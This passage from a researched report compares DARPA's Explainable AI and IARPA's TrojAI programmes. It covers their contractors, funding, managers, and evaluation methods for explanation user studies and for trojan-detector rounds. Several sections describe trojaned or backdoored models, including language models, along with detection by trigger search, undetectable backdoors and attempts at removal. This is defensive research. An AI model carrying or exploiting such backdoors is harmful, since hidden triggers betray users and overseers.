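| SRI International | 3 | 39 |
| ICSI | 1 | 26 |
| Arm | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 120 |

Reese and colleagues found it hard to follow some performers' progress because one performer's submissions could come from several sub-teams of differing ability. A sudden drop in a performer's score might mean that a different sub-team had submitted the detector, or that the same sub-team was trying a riskier idea.

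This makes it difficult to rank the prime contractors from the leaderboard, which is better evidence about individual groups. Peraton had up to four groups trying different approaches, so it had more chances than ICSI to produce the best detector in a round. If the Purdue group did well, that reflected Peraton's choice of partner rather than its own research.

The Army Research Office had planned for a single performer team, which ruled out competition between the winners. In practice, the primes' groups entered separately, the public leaderboard displayed each named team's best result, and Reese and colleagues describe the environment as competitive. The primes could still share ideas and code, as the original plan required.

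### Did the same primes serve in both phases?

All four prime contractors worked in both phases. Perspecta, Arm and SRI had entered rounds by the end of 2020, and ICSI by September 2021. IARPA added the second phase in 2022, and all four teams entered the December 2022 round. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) states that the programme had "continued to work with its primary performers" after growing beyond its planned two years. The agency's November 2024 fact sheet still lists the same four teams.

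The primes do not seem to have faced new outside bidders for the second phase, since IARPA's programme page lists only one call for proposals, from 2019. IARPA may still have reviewed the teams, because Boston University announced in October 2022 that its team had been "selected" for Phase 2. IARPA has not published the criteria for that decision or a list of the first phase's primes. Another prime may therefore have taken part early on and left, although there is no direct evidence of one.

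The universities under the primes may have changed more. Purdue, Stony Brook and San Diego were on the leaderboard by early 2021, and Indiana by September of that year. The earliest dated evidence of UMBC's involvement is a leaderboard entry and a paper from 2022, so it may have joined Arm's team for the second phase. Boston University also appears on the leaderboard under its own name in 2022, but its researchers had published a paper on trojans with SRI in 2021.

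According to SIGNAL Media, the four lead teams finished their work in December, leaving the evaluators to complete a report early the following year. The article does not give the year, but the December must be that of 2024, given the date of IARPA's fact sheet. Peraton's web page from May 2025 still describes its laboratory as a current performer, probably because the company reused IARPA's 2024 article.

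### What the awards were worth

The contract values for the four prime contractors do not appear to be public. Perspecta did not give a value in its announcement, although it published the value of some other research awards, including a DARPA contract worth $1 million over 18 months that it announced in August 2019.

In March 2020 the Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground awarded Perspecta Labs $14.5 million over five years for Autonomous Defensive Cyber Operation, an Army project involving artificial intelligence and cybersecurity that aimed to protect tactical networks. This contract is separate from Perspecta's much smaller TrojAI award, but the two are easy to confuse because a division of the same command handled the TrojAI awards.

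The legal form of the awards is also unclear. The Army Research Office was willing to use contracts, cooperative agreements or grants, whereas DARPA had ruled out grants for Explainable AI. Arm and Perspecta probably had contracts, because the Army's rules did not let recipients make a profit on grants or cooperative agreements.

The 2019 call gives an idea of the programme's planned size. Across all the winners, the Army Research Office expected to support eight to ten senior researchers for a fifth of their time (at most two full-time posts in total), along with 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers each year. Divided equally among four primes, the plan would have paid for about half a senior post and four or five junior researchers per team, plus computing, travel and overheads.

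TrojAI therefore began as a small programme that relied heavily on students, which helps explain why so many of its researchers came from universities. The Army's figures cover only the original two-year plan, and IARPA has not published how many people the second phase supported or what it cost.

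## What did the programme managers decide, and how did it change the work?

Both programmes changed managers partway through. David Gunning and then Matt Turek managed Explainable AI, while TrojAI had at least two managers, Jeff Alstott and Kristopher Reese. Gunning settled most of Explainable AI's direction before the first award. TrojAI changed more during the programme, adding work on language models and the repair of trojaned models only after IARPA had extended its original two-year plan.

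### David Gunning's plan for Explainable AI

Gunning managed Explainable AI until 2019, about halfway through the programme, on his third tour at DARPA. He had earlier led Personalized Assistant that Learns, which produced the technology behind Apple's Siri, and Command Post of the Future, which the US Army adopted as its command-and-control system during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Between tours he held senior posts at several companies and laboratories, including PARC, which later led one of the Explainable AI teams. There is no public evidence that this connection influenced the award.

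DARPA spent a year consulting researchers before it issued the call, but Gunning seems to have shaped the plan personally. In the notes to his slides for DARPA's 2016 proposers' day, he described in the first person what he would ask of the bidders and the evaluator.

Gunning decided early that explanations should serve end users rather than developers. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, an interview from early 2019, he gave the example of a government analyst he had met. Algorithms recommended items for her to investigate, but she had to put her own name on any recommendation she passed on, and she would be blamed if it was wrong. Gunning was glad the programme had not focused on developers, who had less need of DARPA's help because new tools for looking inside neural networks were already appearing.

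In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, he gave an example of what a user might gain. Researchers had trained a network to tell wolves from huskies, then highlighted the parts of each picture that it relied on. These were patches of snow, which appeared in the wolf pictures but not in the husky ones. The network was usually right, so the problem didn't show in its score. But anyone who saw the highlighted snow could guess that the network would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

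The focus on users meant every team had to run experiments on people, which takes longer than scoring a classifier. Each study needed approval from a local ethics board and then from a Defense Department office. In the first year, most teams recruited college students or online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and chose problems that needed little specialist knowledge. Gunning hoped to move later to military personnel and to material closer to an analyst's, such as unclassified satellite video. The early results therefore applied to lay users, and only indirectly to the analyst whose problem he had described.

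Gunning also chose not to rely on deep learning alone, and in his slides he planned for teams to work on each of DARPA's three suggested strategies. This range protected DARPA if one method failed, but it also put money into methods that were attracting less interest elsewhere. By early 2019 he was calling deep learning "the only game in town", and most of the programme's effort had moved towards it. He left the choice of techniques open over the four years and relied on the teams, which included many leading researchers, to bring in new ones so that the programme would not end with obsolete technology.

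The case for trying a range of methods rested partly on a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's chart of that trade-off labelled explainability "notional", so it showed an expectation rather than a measurement. By 2021 he and Turek had seen evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, because the explanations give it more to learn from, though they did not expect this in every case. This evidence weakens the argument that developers must choose between accuracy and explainability, but not the argument for trying several methods when nobody knows which will work.

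His third decision was to fund psychology through a separate award, for work he expected to be mainly theoretical. The psychologists did not have to develop an explainable AI system, but they still had to deliver their computational model as software. The schedule limited their influence on the first systems. Their final report on existing theories was due 12 months into the developers' 18-month first phase, so a team that waited for it would have had six months left to use it.

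Gunning's decision to fund psychology had a lasting effect on how the programme tested its systems. The main product he had asked for, a computational model of explanation due after 24 months, proved too ambitious. The psychologists produced descriptive models instead, which helped the teams design their user studies.

### What changed under Matt Turek

Turek joined DARPA in July 2018 and took over Explainable AI in 2019. He had led a computer-vision team at Kitware, the software company on the Berkeley team. He had no part in choosing the teams, because DARPA had made the awards a year before he arrived. While running Explainable AI, he also managed programmes on detecting manipulated media and on giving machines common sense.

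There is no public statement of what Turek changed. DARPA's largest change around that time was to drop the common test problems, but this shift may have begun before he took charge. In early 2019 Gunning still expected the teams to converge on four or five shared problems. By that summer he and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems, a job the 2016 plan had given to the evaluator. Neither Gunning nor Turek has publicly claimed the decision.

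Turek managed the programme through the release of its public toolkit of code, papers and lessons, but Gunning's 2016 schedule had already required the teams to deliver software for one. Turek remained the official contact after the research ended. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, named him as project lead in May 2022 in *XAI* (2022).

### Jeff Alstott and Kristopher Reese at TrojAI

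IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a staff page archived in December 2020, names Jeff Alstott as the manager of TrojAI and two other programmes. He had a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks. He had earlier held posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*. IARPA listed his research areas as artificial intelligence, forecasting, neuroscience and several other subjects, but not computer security.

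Alstott probably designed TrojAI, since IARPA expects its managers to develop an idea and then run the research. But the staff page does not give his start date, and the earliest announcements quote unnamed officials.

Kristopher Reese was the manager by February 2024, when IARPA quoted him in an article about the programme. He stayed until the end and is the first author of the final report. The date of the handover does not appear to be public, and another manager may have served between the two men. It is therefore unclear who was in charge when IARPA extended the programme in 2022, or whether Reese changed its direction.

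TrojAI was always likely to change managers, because IARPA's managers serve limited terms. A typical programme lasts three to five years, but almost seven passed between TrojAI's proposers' day and its final report.

### Finished models, short rounds and public data

IARPA's most important decision about TrojAI, made before it chose any performers, was that detectors would inspect finished models rather than search training data for signs of tampering. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) describes the draft call, which was limited to image classifiers. In it, IARPA asked for software that could scan about 1,000 models a day without human help, which allows less than a minute and a half per model if the software checks them one at a time.

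Kiran Karra of Johns Hopkins APL, one of the evaluators, thought in 2020 that the AI supply chain would probably always have holes, partly because the best models are so expensive to train that organisations often buy them. A detector for finished models could help these buyers without the seller's cooperation. According to Reese and colleagues, it could also help researchers understand more about how models work internally.

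The drawback was that the programme mostly ignored defences earlier in the supply chain. A developer who controls the training data can check it for poisoned examples before using it, but IARPA left such methods out of TrojAI's initial scope, and the teams explored them only a little. Reese and colleagues conclude that robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain. The early emphasis on speed also conflicted with later results, because searching for an input that triggers the trojan was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds but required a lot of computing.

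Performers worked in short challenge rounds. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text in 2021, object detection and malware screening in 2022, simulated agents in 2023 and network traffic in early 2024. The short rounds gave the teams frequent results and let IARPA add kinds of AI that its first draft had not included.

The rounds also encouraged teams to build for the next test. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted, learning the peculiarities of one round's models and doing worse on others. Each new kind of AI required substantial work, even when the basic method stayed the same. Teams later used models from earlier rounds to make their detectors more general, but did not solve the problem. Many early rounds tested only simple attacks, and IARPA had limited time for more advanced ones.

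IARPA published its data sets and opened the leaderboard to outsiders, hoping that researchers it was not funding would take part. It was still recruiting in September 2023, more than three years after the first round, when ExecutiveGov reported on a competition that NIST and IARPA had opened to anyone able to build a detector. Reese and colleagues admit that they achieved less engagement with the research community than they had hoped for.

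Researchers outside TrojAI used its data. Reese told SIGNAL Media that a team at the Alan Turing Institute used it to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning models and presented the work at a Black Hat security conference. By 2021 an Explainable AI team had also used a TrojAI data set to try out a tool for visualising poisoned training data, which is the clearest technical link between the two programmes.

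Reese, the programme manager, said in an interview that the data seemed to have become a standard for research on such attacks, but he gave only the Turing Institute as an example. Researchers probably found it easier to download the data than to enter the competition, because entrants had to package their software so that the evaluators could run it on hidden models. Publishing the data may therefore have helped outside research more than the leaderboard did.

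### The extension, repair and language models

IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, gave TrojAI's original timetable as two years in Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019). On that timetable, the programme would have finished before Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023. The 2022 extension made possible TrojAI's later work on large language models and most of its work on cybersecurity and simulated agents. IARPA has not said publicly which official proposed or approved the extension.

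The extension also added mitigation, the attempt to remove a trojan while keeping the model useful. Reese and colleagues explain that large models often cost too much to build for it to be practical to discard one because it has a trojan. They also credit a paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), with showing that mitigation might avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. If no test can find a particular trojan, an owner might do better to clean every model, whether or not it seems suspicious.

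Most rounds in the second phase still tested detection, although SIGNAL Media describes the phase as focused on fixing models. The dedicated mitigation rounds came only in June and October 2024, about two years after the extension. Performers had time to try several methods, including training a smaller model to copy a larger one in the hope that the trojan would not transfer, but not to develop the subject fully. Reese and colleagues call the work an initial view and warn that current methods cannot guarantee that a trojan has been removed.

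The decision to inspect finished models made IARPA dependent on what AI companies chose to share, because TrojAI needed the models' weights. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, the month of TrojAI's first round, but kept its weights private. LLaMA was one of the first large language models whose weights researchers could obtain, and Reese and colleagues credit its release with allowing TrojAI to begin work on large language models.

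The first round on large language models came in April 2024, 14 months after LLaMA's release. The evaluators found it harder to produce good clean and trojaned versions of these models, and detectors took longer to run on them. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI felt as if it was "ending too soon". They list models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps in the programme. They also had little opportunity to study attacks on the later stages of training, such as when developers use human feedback to shape a model's behaviour.

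### Later careers and successor programmes

Alstott moved into technology policy. SCAI's biography, *Jeff ALSTOTT*, lists posts at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became the founding director of a centre for technology and security policy at RAND, a research institute, and ran a programme on technology forecasting at the National Science Foundation. He had already worked on forecasting at IARPA, but the biography does not connect any of these later posts with trojans.

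Patrick Shafto, who led the Rutgers team in Explainable AI, joined DARPA as a programme manager in September 2023, according to DARPA's *Patrick Shafto*. He had spent the previous two years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had co-founded Redpoll, a start-up working on human-centred AI.

By May 2024 Shafto was managing DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme (DARPA, 2024). The programme belongs to AI assurance, the effort to establish in advance what a system can be relied on to do. AIQ researchers test whether mathematics can support guarantees about an AI system's capabilities, according to DARPA's *AIQ Artificial Intelligence Quantified*. Shafto studies the mathematics of learning, which fits both AIQ and his method for choosing examples that teach people about a model. As AIQ's manager, a former Explainable AI performer helped set DARPA's research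 agenda. AIQ may not have grown out of the earlier programme, since DARPA's stated reasons for it are the spread of large language models and the lack of insight into when their abilities appear.

Reese and colleagues expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue TrojAI's work, but did not name them. Edwards (2025), in *Rick Muller*, reported that IARPA's director intended to make large language models a major focus of the agency's next programme on AI security. Doubleday, in *IARPA looks to next round of AI cybersecurity research*, also reported a concern that such models might leak secrets.

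IARPA already had a programme, BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which studies the biases, threats and vulnerabilities of language models. In GovCIO Media's *IARPA Director*, Muller called the agency's existing work a good foundation, but was still asking others what the next programme should look like. AIQ and BENGAL have broader stated aims than finding trojans in finished models, so neither directly continues TrojAI.

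SIGNAL Media also reports that Reese hoped TrojAI's methods would be used by an independent body to test AI models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods, and in a form of antivirus software for models already in use. He thought some of the teams might start companies, but could not say whether any would.

### How much was the managers' doing?

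The main decisions in Explainable AI and TrojAI came from several sources, although the agencies' descriptions suggest that a strong manager makes such programmes work. According to IARPA's staff page, the manager is responsible for a programme's goals, test criteria, milestones and money.

| Decision or change | Main source | Manager's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Serve end users, fund several learning methods and make psychology a separate award | DARPA's 2016 announcement | Gunning planned and publicly defended these choices |
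| Drop the common test problems | Experience during the programme | Unclear; the change came around the 2019 handover |
| Inspect finished models automatically | IARPA's 2018 draft and the 2019 call | Alstott probably shaped this, but his role is unconfirmed |
| Run rounds with public data and a leaderboard | IARPA's plan, carried out with NIST | Reese later promoted outside participation |
| Change the scoring metric | Problems the evaluators met in testing | No individual role is public |
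| Extend TrojAI in 2022 | IARPA | The manager at the time is uncertain |
| Add mitigation | The TrojAI team, responding to outside research and demand | Reese oversaw the 2024 rounds |
| Test large language models | Meta's release of LLaMA | Reese was in charge by the first round |

Gunning's decisions are the best evidence for the strong-manager view. He identified a problem that users faced, required teams to have the skills to study it, and paid for psychology research that a machine-learning group might have neglected. In 2021 he, Turek and two colleagues judged that the most effective teams had combined computer science with fields such as experimental psychology. That supports his requirement, although they did not publish a ranking of the teams.

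But the same manager also planned the common problems and the computational model of explanation, and neither succeeded. Explainable AI then continued under Turek with no obvious break. TrojAI also continued after a change of manager, and its move to language models had to wait for a company outside the programme. A good manager may have helped in each case, but neither programme depended on one person staying in charge.

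The managers also wrote or co-wrote the fullest accounts of both programmes. These accounts describe some failures frankly, including TrojAI's limited outside engagement, but they rarely explain who argued for a decision or what alternatives the agency rejected. If a manager prevented a bad decision, they would contain little evidence of it. The evidence for the managers' influence is therefore strongest for the choices written into the calls for proposals, because these set what bidders had to offer, and much weaker for anything after the awards.

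## How did the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychology team test explanations?

The psychologists at IHMC proposed what to measure, the Naval Research Laboratory turned their proposals into a framework for experiments, and each of the eleven learner teams tested its own system. DARPA had planned for the laboratory to test the systems on common problems in the second phase, but dropped the idea. In the final year, the laboratory instead assessed the quality of the teams' experiments. The results suggest when explanations help people, but they can't be used to rank the teams fairly.

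### Who did what

Under DARPA's 2016 call, the teams would run their own tests in the first phase, with help from the evaluator where they needed it. In the second phase, the evaluator would do nearly all the testing work. It would supply the test data and software, find the human subjects, obtain ethical approval and analyse the results. It would also test existing machine-learning methods on the same tasks, with a basic interface, as a baseline for each explainable system.

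DARPA had in mind three kinds of test: automatic checks that developers could run as often as they liked, trials with online workers perhaps once a month, and more demanding experiments with people once a year. Experiments with people became the main evidence. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues still called user studies the "gold standard" for judging explanations.

IHMC and its partners began by reviewing existing research in philosophy, several branches of psychology, and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019), a set of slides, gives a count of 591 for the literature review, and then 152 more. The team used the review to draw up criteria for a good explanation and methods for testing one.

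According to Gunning and Aha, the laboratory then prepared an evaluation framework with IHMC's help, and the learner teams used it as a template for their first experiments. Each team chose a test problem, trained its model, measured its accuracy, and ran an experiment in which people used the system for a set task. The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018.

David Aha of the laboratory and two researchers from a contractor, Knexus Research, contributed to the first evaluation. By the final year, Eric Vorm, a cognitive systems engineer at the laboratory, was leading the evaluation team. Both Aha and Vorm wrote overviews of the programme with its managers, so the main published accounts of the testing come from people who were responsible for it.

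### IHMC's model of how an explanation works

IHMC structured the evaluation by breaking the explanation process into steps. Suppose a system flags a video clip for an intelligence analyst because the clip seems to show people loading two trucks.

1. The system gives the analyst its recommendation and an explanation, perhaps by highlighting the trucks and the people beside them.
2. The explanation changes her mental model, which is her understanding of how the system works and where it fails. She may realise that it looks for people standing near a truck, and could therefore mistake a queue at a food truck for loading.
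3. With a better mental model, she does her job better. She passes on the real cases and drops the false alarms.
4. Her early trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust. She relies on the system for the kinds of clip it handles well, and checks the others herself.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) treats the links between these steps as hypotheses. An explanation might please the analyst without teaching her anything, or teach her something that doesn't help with the task. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. In another, the people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behaviour. A team that measured only one step could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the rest, so IHMC proposed separate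 measures for each.

### The measures

| Measure | What it covers | How researchers take it |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether an explanation has qualities such as clarity and precision | Researchers who did not build the system answer yes-or-no questions about the explanation |
| Satisfaction | How well users feel they understand the system | Users rate a set of statements after working with the system |
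| Mental model | What users actually understand | Users predict what the system will do, describe its reasoning or draw a diagram of it |
| Curiosity | Why users want an explanation | Users tick reasons on a checklist when they ask for one |
| Trust and reliance | Whether users know when to depend on the system | Users rate their trust several times during the task |
| Task performance | How well users do the job with the system's help | Researchers record speed, correct answers, misses and false alarms |

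The laboratory's framework used most of these and added the accuracy of the machine-learning model, because making a system easier to explain might make it less accurate. In its original list, DARPA also gave "extra credit" for correctability, meaning that users could find and correct the system's mistakes, but it expected this to be beyond most machine learning of the time.

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to take. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of IHMC's work, includes a satisfaction scale with statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Users choose one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The scale measures how users feel about an explanation, and they can be satisfied with one they have misunderstood.

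Mental models take more effort to measure. In one method, a researcher breaks an expert's explanation into parts and counts how many of them appear in the user's account. In IHMC's example, the expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contained ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations between them, and six complete statements (such as that a magnet sits on the drive shaft). A user who mentions five of the ten concepts scores 50% for concepts.

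A quicker method is to show users new cases and ask what the system will do. Users can be right by luck, so IHMC advised researchers to also ask how confident users were and why they expected that result. It also recommended using more than one method. To save time, a team could study the mental models of 10 or 12 people in depth. If the people with better mental models also performed better, later experiments could measure performance alone.

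Trust is harder to interpret because more of it is not always better. One statement on IHMC's trust scale is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If the system makes mistakes, a user who strongly agrees trusts it too much. To tell whether a higher score is an improvement, researchers also need to compare the user's decisions with the system's correct and incorrect answers.

IHMC advised teams to measure trust repeatedly, because it can change quickly. A user may start out cautious, gain confidence from a good explanation, and then see the system make a mistake that no person would make. After that, she may doubt everything it does, including what it does well. A single questionnaire at the end would miss these changes.

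### IHMC's test of its own scale

IHMC also tested its satisfaction scale in two stages. First, 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether each proposed statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Fifteen identified themselves as computer scientists, three as psychologists and one as a test pilot. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so IHMC recalculated the results without it.

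Hoffman and colleagues summarised the answers as numbers from -1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.60 among the computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. The recommended minimum was 0.50, but the psychologists accepted 0.43 because they had a fairly large group of raters. Most raters came from the field whose systems the scale would be used to judge, and only one was the kind of operator DARPA wanted to help.

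The second stage was an experiment with eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at IHMC. They read explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works or how a phone finds directions. Some were good explanations written by experts, and others were bad ones written by the researchers, with too little detail, irrelevant material and some errors. The volunteers rated the explanations on the satisfaction scale.

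The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few people it fell just short of statistical significance (reported as p < 0.08, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The printed test statistic, 0.455, does not match that p-value but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

The experiment supports the claim that people give lower scores to deliberately bad explanations. Hoffman and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that the scale was valid. But the evaluators needed to distinguish between serious attempts at explanation, and none of the volunteers rated the output of an explainable AI system.

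### How a team tested its system

The laboratory's framework included four conditions, which Gunning and Aha describe:

- Users work with the explainable system, but it gives no explanations.
- Users work with the same system, and it explains every decision or action.
- Users receive only part of each explanation, which helps to show which features matter.
- Users work with a leading system of the ordinary kind, which cannot explain itself.

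The first two conditions differ only in whether users see explanations, so comparing them measures the effect of the explanations. The fourth shows whether the team had to give up too much accuracy to get them. If users make the right decision in 70% of cases without explanations and 78% with them, the explanations have helped. But if users of the ordinary system are right in 80% of cases, they would do worse with the new one.

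To study what users understood, Oregon State's researchers built a strategy game in which two software agents competed, and showed people a replay. Every few decisions, they paused the replay and asked what an agent would do next. They then played the next part, paused again, and asked participants to describe what the agent had done and explain why they had expected a particular action. In one experiment, participants also pointed out what they thought were errors in the agent's reasoning.

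The researchers could mark the predictions as right or wrong, and the reasons helped them separate understanding from luck. Some questions were about why the agent had not chosen differently, which tests whether a person understands the agent's choice or has only noticed a habit. This approach suited Oregon State's aim of helping test pilots decide whether to accept an autonomous system, because a pilot needs to predict how it will behave in untried situations.

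The questions can also affect the result. *Measures for explainable AI* cites evidence that people learn more about a system when they have to explain it themselves. People who see the machine's explanations and people who don't therefore need to answer the same questions. Otherwise, a team can't tell whether the explanations or the questions helped. Studies like these also measure understanding more directly than performance in a real job, and watching a replay is easier than supervising a drone during a mission.

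### Why DARPA dropped the common problems

The second phase was supposed to make the systems easier to compare. DARPA planned to give each team one of two common problems, in data analysis or autonomy, set by the government evaluator. A team would receive training data or a simulator, and a description of the tasks users might later have to do. It would train its model and add its explanation interface, and the evaluator would then test the whole system with users. The details would change and become more difficult between rounds, so that teams could not build a system for one particular test.

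By November 2017, DARPA had a list of candidate test problems. For data analysis, they included answering questions about images and films, and recognising activities in video. For autonomy, they included the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator and the drone simulator ArduPilot.

The teams never converged on these problems. Gunning and colleagues write that it "quickly became clear" that the programme would learn more by exploring many approaches in many subject areas. They do not explain what made this clear, but the claim is plausible, given how much the teams' methods and subjects differed. A common problem would probably have forced some teams to rebuild their systems and favoured those whose methods already suited it.

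DARPA's 2016 call asked bidders for test problems general enough for several approaches, to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". The programme ended up much closer to that outcome than DARPA had intended. It also lost another possible way to compare the teams when IHMC could not build its computational model, which was supposed to predict each year how well the different systems' explanations would work.

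Three major evaluations still took place, one in the first phase and two in the second. For the final year, Vorm's group developed the Explanation Scoring System, which rated the design of each user study. The system covered the task, subject area, explanations, interface, choice of users, hypothesis, and data collection and analysis.

DARPA had first planned a different job for the laboratory. A high score meant that a team had designed a sound experiment, even if its explanations helped no one. The scoring system could improve every team's evidence, and it gave computer scientists with little experience of psychology a standard to work to. But the teams still designed and ran the studies of their own systems, whereas in TrojAI the evaluators ran every detector on hidden models.

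### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked on their own, often as paid online workers. Researchers can reach more people this way, but they can't easily see whether someone is confused or has stopped paying attention.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but this preference is little evidence of whether the explanations were useful. Gunning and colleagues found that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help. On an easy task, most people can make the right decision without an explanation.

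Explanations could also make users perform worse, because reading and interpreting them during a task took mental effort. Designers therefore have to match the explanation to the job. A detailed account of the evidence may help an analyst who has a difficult clip and plenty of time, but it could slow down an operator who has seconds to act.

Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases near the limits of its abilities. This fits DARPA's original purpose, since an analyst gains most from an explanation that exposes a false alarm. It also means average scores can understate the benefit. If a system is right 95 times in 100, an explanation that helps users only with the other five will barely change their overall score, even if those five mistakes are the ones that matter.

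The programme also found that measures of an explanation's effect could change over time. A short experiment may therefore poorly predict how someone will use a system after months of practice. Most of the programme's participants were not analysts or drone operators with that kind of experience.

Berkeley tested a system that could explain itself and take advice from its users. Users trusted it significantly more than a system that only gave explanations, and Gunning and colleagues thought people would probably prefer systems they could correct quickly. But higher trust was not in itself the programme's goal. Users might trust a system they can advise more because their advice has improved it, or just because they feel in control of it.

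These findings are useful to designers, but they are general lessons from many separate experiments. Gunning and colleagues do not combine the results into an estimate of how much explanations help. Some findings may rest on only a few of the studies, so the large number of participants doesn't make them all equally certain. Outside the programme, some studies have found that explanations improve people's decisions, while others have found little effect or even harm.

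### Can anyone rank the teams?

Each team's results depended on its own task, users and measures, so a larger improvement does not necessarily mean better explanations. The team may have chosen a task that left more room for improvement or, in good faith, one that suited its method. The laboratory could give an unsuitable task a low score, but that would not show how another team's system would have performed on the same task.

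Other researchers saw the same problem across the field. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) found that the inventors of the measures it reviewed had all tested them on very specific applications, and suggested a common benchmark. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how explanations affect people working with AI agents, attributed slow progress partly to the lack of standard measurements and clear comparisons between methods.

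The main case against a common test comes from IHMC, where Hoffman and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the user knows, needs and wants to do. A doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. A common test would have to choose one kind of user and one purpose, and the system that scored best might do badly with other users or purposes.

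The psychologists also argued that a 90% success rate for users of an explainable system means little until someone decides what the task requires. A surgeon with that success rate would be outstanding in spinal surgery but barely adequate in treating carpal tunnel syndrome. IHMC could supply the measurements, but it thought setting the pass mark was a matter of policy.

This is a good argument for testing explanations on several tasks but a weaker one for having no shared tests, because some teams were already working on similar problems. By 2019, Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN and Rutgers all listed answering questions about images among their test problems, and Berkeley, Charles River and Oregon State all listed StarCraft II. The laboratory could have given the teams in each group the same questions or games and recruited the same kind of users. That would have allowed some direct comparisons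 without forcing any team into an unfamiliar field, though it would not have ranked all eleven teams.

IHMC had also suggested a measure that could work across different tasks. Researchers would count how many cases a user had to complete successfully before reaching a set standard, and the system whose users needed the fewest would rank highest. Hoffman and colleagues thought this could put the systems on a "level playing field". The measure would work only if the standards were equally demanding, which is difficult to arrange when one user is identifying steps in a cooking video and another is judging a drone.

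### The psychologists' scorecard

IHMC later developed a way of comparing what different systems offer their users without giving them all the same task. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, proposed it partly for contrasting the approaches that developers had taken. The psychologists had applied an early version to the programme's first systems. The later version has seven levels:

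| Level | What the system gives the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | The features it used, for example as highlighted parts of an image |
| 2 | Examples of cases it got right |
| 3 | Examples of cases it got wrong |
| 4 | The rules or reasoning behind its decisions |
| 5 | Reasons for its failures |
| 6 | A way to explore how its answer would change if the case were different |
| 7 | A way to give it feedback, so that both the system and the user's understanding can improve |

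The scorecard grew out of discussions with system developers early in the programme. It takes a different view of users from the original four-step model, which assumes that users absorb the explanations they are given. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) call this "spoon feeding" in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*. In their view, people work out how a system behaves by comparing cases, forming ideas and testing them. A useful system supports that process, and examples of its failures are especially valuable because they let users discover that an idea is wrong.

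On this view, many explanations popular at the time were insufficient. Hoffman had already warned in 2019 against assuming that highlighted images show what a machine "pays attention to". He also thought developers had forgotten lessons from earlier expert systems and teaching software.

The psychologists tested the scorecard on 34 systems described in articles from 2019 to 2021, including some from outside the programme. Many offered only low-level explanations. But two DARPA-funded projects produced systems that let users manipulate the explanations, which the psychologists cite as evidence that level 7 is achievable.

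The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems. They reached full agreement after bringing in a third rater, discussing the differences and refining the definitions. The levels describe the kind of help a system offers, and a higher level does not guarantee that users will perform better. A system that lets people explore hundreds of alternatives might teach a patient analyst a lot but overwhelm a busy one, so a team would still have to test it with its intended users.

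## How did NIST and its partners test the trojan detectors?

TrojAI's evaluators ran every team's detectors themselves, on the same machines and the same hidden models. Explainable AI never had a common test of this kind. But TrojAI's evaluators also chose the trojans, trained the models and set the scoring rules, and these choices all affected which detectors scored well.

### The four evaluators

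NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, ran the test machines and the leaderboard, and trained many of the models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). It does not mention the Software Engineering Institute or Sandia National Laboratories, which probably joined later. In November 2024, IARPA listed both as partners, along with NIST and APL.

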